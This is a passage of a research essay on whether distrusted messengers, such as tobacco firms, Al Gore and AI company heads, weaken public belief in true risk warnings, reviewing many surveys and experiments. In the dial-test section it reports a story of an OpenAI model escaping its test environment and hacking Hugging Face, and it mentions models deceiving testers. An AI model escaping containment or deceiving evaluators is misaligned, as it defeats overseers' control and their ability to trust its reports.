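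Smokers doubt the claims. *Smokers' and Young Adult Non-Smokers' Perceptions and Perceived Impact* describes focus groups in which one smoker asked of a statement about snus, "where are they getting that from?" Others wanted statistics, or said that vaping seemed about as bad as smoking. They objected that the claims were vague or contradicted what they already believed, and both objections would apply whoever made the claim. To find out how much the company's name matters, researchers would have to attribute the same accurate claim to a tobacco company and to a health agency. The experiment with 270 people suggests that the company's name would hurt a vague claim more than a specific one.

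Companies also study how people respond to such claims. *Effects of a Modified Exposure Claim for an e-Cigarette on Claim Comprehension* (Magnani, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood a claim about a Philip Morris International e-cigarette and how it changed their view of the risks. The research team includes employees of the company, so a skeptic would have to trust it about both the product and the research on its advertising.

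In medicine, researchers who take money from industry usually have to declare it and let readers judge. Van Zyl-Smit and Grigg (2018), in *Does the source of funding matter?*, regard tobacco money as far more complicated, and many health researchers refuse it altogether. In 2004 the leaders of a scientific society on tobacco-related disease issued a position statement after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. Hedley (2004) records in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* that these were the only two to do so in the society's three-year history.

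The refusal became much more public in 2017, when Philip Morris International promised $80 million a year for 12 years to set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said its goal was to end smoking, and it promoted products such as IQOS as less harmful alternatives. In January 2018 the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada announced they would not work with it, according to *Heated tobacco products*. The World Health Organization (WHO) also refused, and in 2019 its director-general urged governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reports.

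*The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* approves of the refusals and attributes them entirely to the foundation's funding and its role as an industry proxy, "rather than a judgement on its specific advocacy points". The refusals extended distrust of a company to other speakers as a deliberate policy. Researchers who took the foundation's money could expect others to treat them as part of the industry, whatever they found.

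Besides the source of the money, the critics had evidence from the foundation's own governing documents. According to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, these made the funding conditional on work toward goals that matched the company's. Legacy's money also came from the tobacco companies, but a legal settlement had forced them to pay it, and state officials and health experts sat on Legacy's board. Legacy could therefore use the money to attack the companies. Control of the money seems to be a better guide to independence than its source.

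Refusing to work with a foundation is also different from disbelieving its results. WHO could accept that heated tobacco is less harmful than cigarettes and still refuse, because a partnership would have improved the company's reputation. But a smoker who hears that every major health body has shunned the foundation may conclude that its claims about safer products are false, even though none of those bodies refused for that reason.

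### What carries over to AI companies

Unlike Philip Morris, which left the worst consequences of smoking out of its advertisements, Altman and Amodei have warned about the worst consequences of AI. Their warnings therefore resemble a direct public health advertisement with a tobacco company's name on it. In the experiment with 270 people, the company's name made such an advertisement less credible, but its direct content made up for part of the loss. AI companies will probably regain less credibility this way, because nobody has experienced human extinction caused by AI, whereas many people know someone who smoked and fell ill, so a blunt advertisement about cancer fits what they have seen.

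In the California experiment, students thought better of tobacco companies after watching the companies' own anti-smoking advertisements. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that a company can be candid about risks without losing trust, but it also gives some support to critics who think warnings are good publicity. The advertisements were mild, however, and concerned a danger that viewers already knew about. A company that announces a new and much larger danger could get a different reaction.

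"truth" also showed that people who distrust an industry can be easier to persuade of a risk. According to *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry had 1.6 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies lie. Those with more negative views of the companies also tended to have progressed less toward regular smoking. Campaigners against AI companies could try something similar, but they would have to choose their accusation carefully. Tobacco companies denied the danger, so calling them liars supported the case against smoking. If campaigners persuade people that AI companies lie about everything, people may decide that the companies' extinction warnings are lies too. Accusing the companies of recklessness avoids this problem because it implies that their product is dangerous.

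Court-ordered statements would suit some claims about AI but not others. Kessler established from internal documents that the tobacco companies had manipulated nicotine. A court or regulator could likewise make an AI company disclose how many tests it ran and how often its model deceived the testers, which would help with selective publication. But no court can find out from a company's files how likely human extinction is. A compulsory warning about that would only be as credible as the experts the court or regulator relied on.

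The largest difference is that independent scientists had long since settled that smoking kills by the time Philip Morris told teenagers not to smoke. Teenagers who ignored the company could hear the same thing from a doctor, a teacher or a warning on the pack, so their distrust did them little harm. People who ignore Amodei can turn to Hinton or Bengio, but they will also find respected researchers who think the danger is remote. Without an agreed answer, they can more easily let their opinion of the companies decide what they believe about the risk.

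## Climate change: messengers whose politics or conduct discredit the message

A correct warning can fail because much of the audience dislikes the people who give it. Climate scientists came to agree almost unanimously that human activity is warming the planet, yet over the same years many Americans became less worried about it. Some of the best-known people who warned about it were politicians those Americans already opposed. Others, including some scientists, seemed not to follow their own advice.

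### How worry about the climate became partisan

In 1989, Gallup found that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount. The gap between the parties grew to 27 percentage points by 2001 and 44 points by 2016, when 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried, as Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster recount in *The great divide* (2017).

Many researchers blame fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks for campaigns to make the public doubt climate science. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (2025) describes these campaigns as well funded. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think Democratic politicians also contributed to this doubt, without meaning to. Voters who know little about an issue look for cues, or signals of where politicians stand on it. They take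 a cue from their own party as a reason to agree, and may take one from the opposing party, called an out-group cue, as a reason to disagree.

Merkley and Stecula studied coverage of climate change since the 1980s in large newspapers and on ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News. In The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, they report that politicians appeared in this coverage increasingly often. Democrats' messages were more common than Republicans' and consistently favored climate action. Republicans' messages were ambiguous until Barack Obama became president, and only a small fraction of them denied the scientific consensus. A Republican who followed the news would have known what Democrats wanted but would have had only a vague idea of what Republican leaders thought.

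Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined whether these cues changed opinions. They combined nearly 200 polls into measures of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014, and compared these over time with party cues in the news, which they measured using software. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, and concluded that Democratic cues had caused a backlash.

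The comparison over time can't easily show why cues and skepticism moved together. Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when Republican politicians and industry groups campaign hardest against it. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers controlled which cues people saw. But participants read just one cue in an online survey, which is very different from hearing a party's position for twenty years.

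Other researchers give more weight to what Republicans said. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) uses 74 surveys to build a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. Politicians' cues and the economy had the largest effects on concern, while scientific information had very little effect and extreme weather had none. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) links two declines in concern to Republican campaigns. The first campaign began in 2007 and questioned whether the problem was serious, and the second began in late 2009 and opposed a climate bill in the Senate. But the index covers the whole public, so it can't show whether Republican voters were following their own leaders or reacting against Democrats.

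Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. How closely conservatives followed the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it did not predict their doubts about evolution. They therefore seem to have learned to doubt climate change from political debate rather than from a general suspicion of science. This fits both the backlash and the organized denial explanations, since conservatives who follow the news hear from both sides.

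Merkley and Stecula's finding that few Republicans denied the science in the news counts against a simple version of the organized denial explanation. But denial campaigns had other channels, such as books and talk radio. Carmichael and colleagues found that when the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh spent more time on climate change, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned. The two explanations are also compatible, since dislike of Democrats could have given Republican voters a motive to doubt the warnings and the denial campaigns could have given them reasons.

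Carmichael and colleagues also found signs of a backlash. More coverage on PBS, the public broadcaster, coincided with more concern among Democrats and less among Republicans. More coverage on CNN and the three commercial networks, which Republicans may regard as less partisan, coincided with more concern among Republicans. These results are fragile because they rest on 54 quarters of data, so the researchers could test only a few news outlets at a time. PBS and the commercial networks also probably increased their coverage at the same moments, which makes their effects hard to separate. Using the same method, the researchers also found that Republicans became less concerned about climate change when more of the country had extreme weather.

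### How much was Al Gore responsible?

People often blame Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, for the partisan split on climate change because of his May 2006 documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*. He did appear often in climate coverage. The table gives the share of climate stories that featured him, from Merkley and Stecula's article.

| News source | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 48% | 57% |
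| ABC, CBS and NBC | 16% | 23% |
| Highest-circulation newspapers | 13% | 17% |

Senator Jim Inhofe, a leading Republican denier of climate change, appeared in none of Fox's climate stories in 2006 and 1% of them in 2007. Merkley and Stecula infer that Gore probably helped turn Republicans against his message, because they saw him as another Democrat they disliked.

The figures measure how often people saw Gore, not how they reacted. The film also came too late to have started the split, since the parties were already 27 points apart in 2001. It could explain at most part of the increase to 42 points in 2010. But Gore was vice president from 1993 to 2001, so Republicans may have associated the issue with him long before the film. According to *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a critique of a report by Jeffrey Heninger, the report dates the split to around 1990 and especially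 the mid-1990s.

Brulle and Jenkins found that Gore's film strongly raised public concern, though only for about a year. It could still have put Republicans off if it raised concern among other people by more. But Carmichael and colleagues found no measurable link between the amount of climate coverage on Fox and Republicans' concern. That is some evidence against the theory that Gore put Republicans off, because Fox is where they would have seen the most of him.

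Fox also chose to feature him at least twice as often as the networks did. Campaigners can't stop a hostile news channel from making an unpopular person the face of their cause. Amodei could play a similar role for AI, since some political attacks on AI safety already tie it to Anthropic.

The share of Republicans who were worried about climate change fell from two-thirds in 1989 to 40%. If they had simply ignored Gore, the share would have stayed about the same. Something else lowered it, whether a backlash against Democrats, the denial campaigns or both. If it was the backlash, Republicans had come to distrust the argument as well as the politicians.

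### Scientists with large carbon footprints

A climate scientist who flies across the country to tell people to fly less can be accused of hypocrisy. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys that tested how much this matters. Participants read about a climate researcher who advises people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transportation, and the description of the researcher's own carbon footprint varied at random.

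Study participants found researchers with large carbon footprints much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). This was true even of participants who considered climate change important. Using a lot of energy at home hurt a researcher's credibility more than flying did. Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect* calls this surprising, since flying contributes much more to a researcher's footprint, but participants may have excused flights as part of the job.

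In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) then asked whether a researcher's conduct also affects support for public policies. They had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a leading climate researcher with over 150 publications. He recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power, and someone in the audience asks how much energy he uses at home. In one version he has a modest house, efficient appliances and green electricity. In the other he has a large house with a high energy bill, and has not bothered with efficient appliances or green electricity.

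On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher averaged +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. The wasteful researcher's score is close to neutral, so participants on average were undecided about him rather than distrustful. The scale may also exaggerate the damage to his credibility, because his behavior contradicted his advice and one of the six items measured consistency between the two.

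The researcher's conduct affected support for his policies much less than it affected his credibility. For five of the six policies, participants who read about the wasteful researcher gave about 0.2 points less support on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance. Credibility was lower by 22% of its scale's range, and support for the five policies by about 5%. Every participant heard from one of the two researchers, so the lower support may mean that the wasteful one failed to persuade people, not that he turned any of them against the policies.

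Attari and colleagues also report much larger differences in policy support between participants who found the researcher credible and those who didn't. Of the 81 who gave a carbon tax advocate a credibility score above +0.75, 69 supported the tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who scored him below −0.50. But people who already like a carbon tax are more inclined to trust someone who recommends one, so we can infer little from this pattern about how much credibility persuades people.

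Attari and colleagues asked survey respondents whether climate change is happening and used the answers to help predict credibility and policy support. They did not test whether the researcher's large house affected those answers, so his conduct may have reduced his credibility without making anyone doubt the danger.

A researcher can regain credibility by changing his behavior. In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, some read that a researcher who used to waste energy at home had moved to a smaller house and installed solar panels. Others read only that he had bought efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. Both versions of him were about as credible as the researchers in the 2016 surveys who had small footprints all along. Participants seem to have judged him on his current behavior and forgiven his past waste. But they answered minutes after reading an invented story, and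 a real audience with a grudge might be less forgiving.

### "Why do you build it?"

Heads of AI companies face a stronger version of the objection raised against climate scientists who fly. One scientist's flights add almost nothing to global warming, but Altman and Amodei run companies that make the technology they warn about. Skeptics ask why they would build it if they really thought it could kill everyone.

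Their usual answer is that someone else would build it anyway, and less safely. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be among the leaders.

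Company heads say that if they didn't build AI, someone less careful would. A listener who accepts this reason no longer has to think them either insincere or mad. The wasteful climate researcher had no such excuse. One item on the credibility scale was whether he had good reasons for his behavior, and the story included none.

But the answer depends on two claims that a distrustful listener will doubt. The first is that rivals would get to the same point about as soon without this company. This is hard to check, and each new company gives the others a reason to hurry. The second is that this company is more careful than its rivals, which listeners largely have to take on trust. Several companies make the same claim. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, but at most one of the three can be the most careful. The answer is also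 suspiciously convenient, since it lets people who fear a technology make a fortune from it.

A listener who rejects a company head's justification for building AI still has little reason to think AI is safe. People often do things they know are dangerous, like the doctor who smokes while telling patients to quit. A company head who builds AI despite believing it could cause extinction may be ambitious, reckless or mistaken about the competition, and reckless developers would make a catastrophe more likely.

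The reformed researcher regained credibility, which suggests that a company could do the same by changing its behavior, even partly. The closest equivalent for an AI company is holding back a product, but when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, Altman described the launch as marketing. People had less reason to suspect the researcher who bought light bulbs of reforming for show, because he had nothing to sell.

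### Messengers chosen to be trusted

People who reject a true claim because of who makes it might accept it from someone else. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) tested this with 1,850 people in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. Each person read an appeal stressing the threat climate change poses to either the environment or US national security. The researchers attributed the appeal to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders or climate scientists, or gave no source, as they explain in *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats* in The Conversation.

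The appeal was most effective when it came from Republican or military leaders. A Republican who calls for action on the climate surprises the audience, like the criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement. Military leaders were especially persuasive about national security, where people regard them as experts. But when climate scientists made the national security appeal, people saw less of a threat, according to the Center for Climate & Security (2019), a research institute. The participants may have thought the scientists were straying from their field. AI researchers could have a similar problem when they talk about bioterrorism or unemployment.

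The experiment divided its readers among ten combinations of message and source, with only about 185 readers for each, so one surprising result could easily be due to chance. It also attributed messages to Republican leaders, few of whom were saying anything similar, and a real campaign can't use messengers who disagree with it.

In research published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues spent a month showing online videos about global warming to residents of two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included evangelical Christians and retired members of the military, whom the researchers expected skeptical Republicans to trust. According to The Journalist's Resource, Republicans became considerably more likely to understand that global warming is real and could affect future generations, and the videos also convinced some Democrats.

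This is better evidence than a survey experiment because people saw the videos in ordinary life. But all the videos used speakers chosen to be trusted, so the improvement may have come as much from a month of repeated facts as from the speakers. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to show other residents the same facts presented by someone like Gore.

Still, the Republicans who changed their minds had spent years hearing about climate change from politicians they disliked. Any damage this did to the argument's credibility was at least partly reversible.

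### How AI differs from climate change

Opinion on AI is much less partisan than opinion on climate change. In the ratings that Walter and colleagues collected, liberals and conservatives disagreed far less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. Americans who distrust AI companies also don't belong mainly to one party. A Republican who rejected Gore's warnings could turn to Republican leaders for a different opinion, but someone who rejects Amodei's has no obvious party line to adopt. Distrust of AI companies is therefore more likely to leave people of all parties unsure than to divide them by party, at least until politicians take clear sides.

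Scientists are more divided about AI than about climate change. Carmichael and colleagues cite an estimate that 97% of the relevant climate research supports the view that people are causing global warming. A retired general can tell skeptical Republicans about that agreement. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed had no such agreement about the risk of extinction, so even a perfectly trusted messenger would have to explain an uncertain risk.

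Agreement among AI researchers might help less than one would hope. Carmichael and colleagues found that Democrats became more concerned when popular science magazines ran more climate stories, but Republicans did not. They also found that major scientific reports had no measurable effect on either party. Their data begin in 2001, and many Republicans may already have stopped listening to climate scientists by then.

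People who want to keep AI risk from becoming partisan may have only a few years to do it. In 1989, climate change was no more partisan than AI is now, with one percentage point separating the two parties. By 2001, the gap was 27 points.

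## Experiments and message tests on who warns about AI

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland compared messengers on climate change by attributing the same appeal to different people. Researchers could run a similar experiment with a short warning that advanced AI may cause human extinction. They would randomly assign participants to four groups. Three would read the warning, attributed to the head of an AI company, to a university scientist with no stake in one, or to nobody. The fourth would read no warning. Everyone would then estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is.

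If readers of the company head's version ended up less worried than readers of the scientist's, comparing both groups with readers of the unsigned version would show whether the gap came from distrust of the company head or respect for the scientist. Hovland and Weiss could not separate these two explanations when they compared Pravda with Oppenheimer. If readers of the company head's version ended up less worried than people who had read nothing, their distrust would have extended to the argument itself.

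The researchers could test for spillover to other speakers by then showing everyone a second warning, from a different independent scientist. If people who had first read the company head's version found this scientist less convincing than people who had first read the unsigned one, the company head's name must have caused the difference, since both groups would have read the same words.

The experiment would need about 3,200 people, far fewer than the 10,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited. In their first experiment, extinction headlines moved readers' ratings by 0.28 points out of five. If a company's name halved that effect, the researchers would need to detect a gap of 0.14 points. Assuming a standard deviation of one point, they would need about 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

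Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner describes a 2026 search for research on how to talk to the public about AI risk. The closest study they found compared messages. Other researchers have tested parts of the question, usually while studying something else.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each line of a script as they listen to it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

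In the first round, on July 28 and 29, Engagious argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had "a sizable persuasive effect", and people stopped seeing the future dangers as far-fetched fearmongering.

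Engagious changed both the messenger and the argument, so the result doesn't establish that company heads are bad messengers. The first script relied on somebody's opinion, while the second described something that had happened. Conservatives might have been just as unmoved by a professor's opinion, and Amodei might have done well if he had told the Hugging Face story himself. Engagious would have needed to test all four combinations of messenger and argument to separate their effects.

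The story also suits an audience that distrusts AI companies. The first script gave listeners a reason to worry only if they trusted the company heads. In the second, OpenAI had lost control of its own model, which people who already thought the company careless had no trouble believing.

Engagious made other changes between the rounds that may have helped. It dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Admitting a weakness can make a speaker seem more honest, so people may have warmed to the script before they heard about Hugging Face.

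Focus groups are small, and participants hear each other's opinions. Engagious does not report the number of people or their scores, so readers cannot judge how large "sizable" was. It also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, which it tested about two weeks apart.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to interpret, because the script combined three very different men. Conservatives might have been open to Musk but put off by the other two, or they might have been harder to persuade of a catastrophe whoever warned them.

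Participants in the first round supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the second round, conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". The measures in the script included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If the company heads failed to persuade conservatives that catastrophe was plausible, this seems to have reduced support for rules very little.

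Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, cheaper food and a stronger economy. People who doubt the industry's warnings may therefore doubt its promises too. Amodei had predicted this disbelief when he argued that a cheerful advertising campaign would fail.

### Experiments that randomly varied the messenger

An experiment in China comes closer to the ideal design. In Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly varied whether the post came from an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. The risk was also either "visible" or "invisible". Participants rated how credible the information was and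 how much they feared AI. Zhang measured their trust in AI and in science before and after the post.

The experiment took place in April 2026, and Zhang released the raw data in June, but there appears to be no published paper with the results. The data could show whether Chinese readers find a warning less credible from an AI company than from scientists. They might also show whether a company's warning reduces trust in other speakers, for example if people trusted science less after reading the company's warning but not after reading the same warning from a newspaper.

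Even so, the data could not settle the question. The experiment had no unsigned post and no group that read nothing. Participants did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and fear of AI is only a rough substitute for that estimate. With only about 106 readers per source, the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations between two sources, and the effect of a company's name could easily be smaller than that. Chinese opinion of Chinese AI companies may also be quite different from American opinion of OpenAI.

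A larger American experiment does have published results, but it did not test AI companies as messengers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 people either no message or a short text about AI and the environment. Some texts said that AI saves energy, and others said that it uses as much as whole countries do. Each text was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet reporting scientists' findings.

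Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved the average.

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of the message mattered a great deal and the messenger hardly at all. The texts about environmental harm even made people about 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and this effect was statistically significant for both messengers. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the measured outcomes: people who read the positive text were keener on an AI-enabled fridge if a scientist had recommended the technology. With so many outcomes, this one result could easily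 be due to chance.

The experiment compared two respectable messengers, so it cannot show how people respond to a distrusted one, and campaigners would go too far if they concluded from it that it does not matter who delivers a warning about AI. Neither messenger had anything to gain, and the news outlet was reporting the scientists' findings, so a reader who trusted scientists had reason to believe both. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, Americans named both university researchers and independent technology journalists among the people they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared a trusted source, Oppenheimer, with a distrusted one, Pravda.

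### Musk's warnings and Amodei's prediction about jobs

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports a poll of 1,087 US adults, who spoke their answers into a microphone between March 23 and April 3. They heard that Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, had called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. They then said whether they trusted him to manage the risks.

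Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many people, according to Slingshot Strategies. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building AI while warning about it. A sizable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to handle the danger.

These answers suggest that people can distrust a messenger and still take the message seriously. Fear of AI may be a reason to distrust Musk, since a more dangerous technology needs a more careful person in charge. But Slingshot Strategies asked only whether people trusted Musk, so its impression that the warnings had an effect rests on what respondents happened to mention. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether respondents would have worried more if a scientist had said the same thing.

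The rest of the interview probably hurt Musk as well. In another question, Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women and more than 23,000 of children. If the pollster asked its questions in the order it reports them, respondents heard this before they judged whether Musk could manage AI's risks.

Most respondents did not know enough about the AI companies to tell them apart. An experimenter who attributes a warning to Amodei should therefore say who he is, because many readers will otherwise have no opinion of him. But people's views of Grok depended mainly on what they already thought of Musk, so an experiment that used only Musk as its company head would partly measure his personal reputation.

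Respondents also learned that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company. People from both parties praised the refusal, and some saw the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. Slingshot Strategies did not ask whether this made Anthropic's warnings about AI more believable, which would have been a useful test.

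An earlier study measured people's estimates of the chance of extinction before and after they saw media items about AI risk. It used ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands, and counted an item as effective for anyone whose estimate rose. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* lists the items, which included a video of Musk's warnings, a CNN report on a warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, and a Salon article asking why society entrusts such a dangerous technology to the heads of technology companies. The study found that such items could raise people's estimates. But Musk and Hawking did not make the same argument in the same words, so comparing their effects would not separate the influence of the speaker from that of the content.

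People seem more willing to accept a company head's prediction when it concerns jobs. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in the UK agreed. Slingshot Strategies showed Americans much the same prediction, attributed to "an AI executive", and 48% expressed fear of AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it.

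If the British respondents knew the prediction was Amodei's, most of them believed a warning from the head of an AI company. If they didn't know, the poll shows only that most of them found the idea plausible. The American respondents knew that an executive had made the prediction, but they said how it made them feel, not whether they believed it. Neither poll included a version of the prediction from an independent economist, who might have persuaded more people.

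### Why people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

The earliest evidence on how the public received the company heads' warning comes from a survey of 2,407 people on June 2 and 3, 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used the survey to estimate that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Half of the public put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15% or higher, though the most common answer was about 1%.

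Rethink Priorities, the research group that ran the survey, then asked 1,101 other Americans to explain their opinion of the statement in their own words. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the answers of the 342 who disagreed. The table gives the share who mentioned each reason, and some mentioned more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
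| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Distrust of AI companies is not on the list. The coders created a category for the objection that AI has no physical body, which only two people raised, so they would probably have created one for distrust if it had come up more than a few times.

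However, respondents may not have been thinking about the companies. Rethink Priorities describes showing people the statement but does not mention showing them who had signed it. People who saw only the statement could not have discounted it because of its signatories unless they already knew that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were among them. The survey is therefore much better evidence about how people respond to the message than about how they respond to the messenger.

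A few people mentioned technology companies, but none accused them of hype. One argued that AI takeover was implausible because AI companies "clearly can control exactly what it does", since they had managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Another complained that the "tech giants" had let social media run amok, but still thought people should embrace AI.

People's stated reasons may also not be the real causes of their opinions. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have rationalized after the fact. In Barnes's experiments, a conflict of interest swayed participants even when they were told to ignore their attitude toward the researcher. A person who dislikes technology executives may rank AI lower because of that dislike, yet sincerely believe the reason is climate change.

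Some of the answers are now out of date. One person felt the danger was far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably transcribe a text message. The company heads have become much better known since 2023, so a survey today might well find distrust among the main reasons. Rethink Priorities could test this just by repeating its question, once with the signatories' names and once without.

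A commenter on the 2023 report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggested that people judge AI risk by whether people like them are worried, and that the field relied too heavily on "nerdy white men" as messengers. David Moss, who wrote the report, replied that an experiment with different messengers would be "relatively straightforward". He doubted the theory, however, because women supported AI regulation and a pause more than men did, and were more inclined to expect harm. If people mainly trusted messengers who resembled them, one would expect men to be more concerned than women. But women may have other reasons to worry about AI, which could hide such an effect.

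### Is extinction a weak message whoever delivers it?

Many people who disagreed with the statement objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, or thought other problems were more urgent. They might have raised the same objections if a professor had made the statement. The companies' warnings may therefore fail because extinction is a weak message, and the companies' reputation may have little to do with it.

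*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

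Jobs was the top-ranked theme and children also did well, while existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and ranked only fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect human extinction to anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI.

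In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, reached a similar result in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the group scored how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act.

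Jobs scored highest in the United States but finished well behind the environment in Britain. These results may not conflict, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme in the American study. Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so that result is unlikely to be a quirk of either. Each theme in the American study had only three messages, so a single bad one could sharply lower its score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

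Both studies measured willingness to act, not belief in the risk. Someone could think human extinction quite likely but sign a petition against a data center instead, because they can imagine that campaign succeeding. Participants in the American study also had to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Neither study was designed to compare messengers. Social Change Lab, in its plan on the project funding site Manifund, proposed varying the harm but did not mention varying who describes it.

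The message seems to have a stronger effect in studies that measure beliefs about AI, such as Hoes and Gilardi's. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human terms had little immediate effect on readers' opinions, but a text warning of AI's dangers had a substantial one.

The largest reported change came at a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if nothing impeded its development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs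 and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and was already far more worried than the public, so the event does not show how a typical person would react. It also had no control group, and people who have just heard a long argument may report more agreement than they will feel a week later. But the newcomers' reaction suggests that the argument can persuade people who are willing to hear it at length. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages too short to include an argument. The companies' warnings also mostly reach the public as a sentence or two in a news story.

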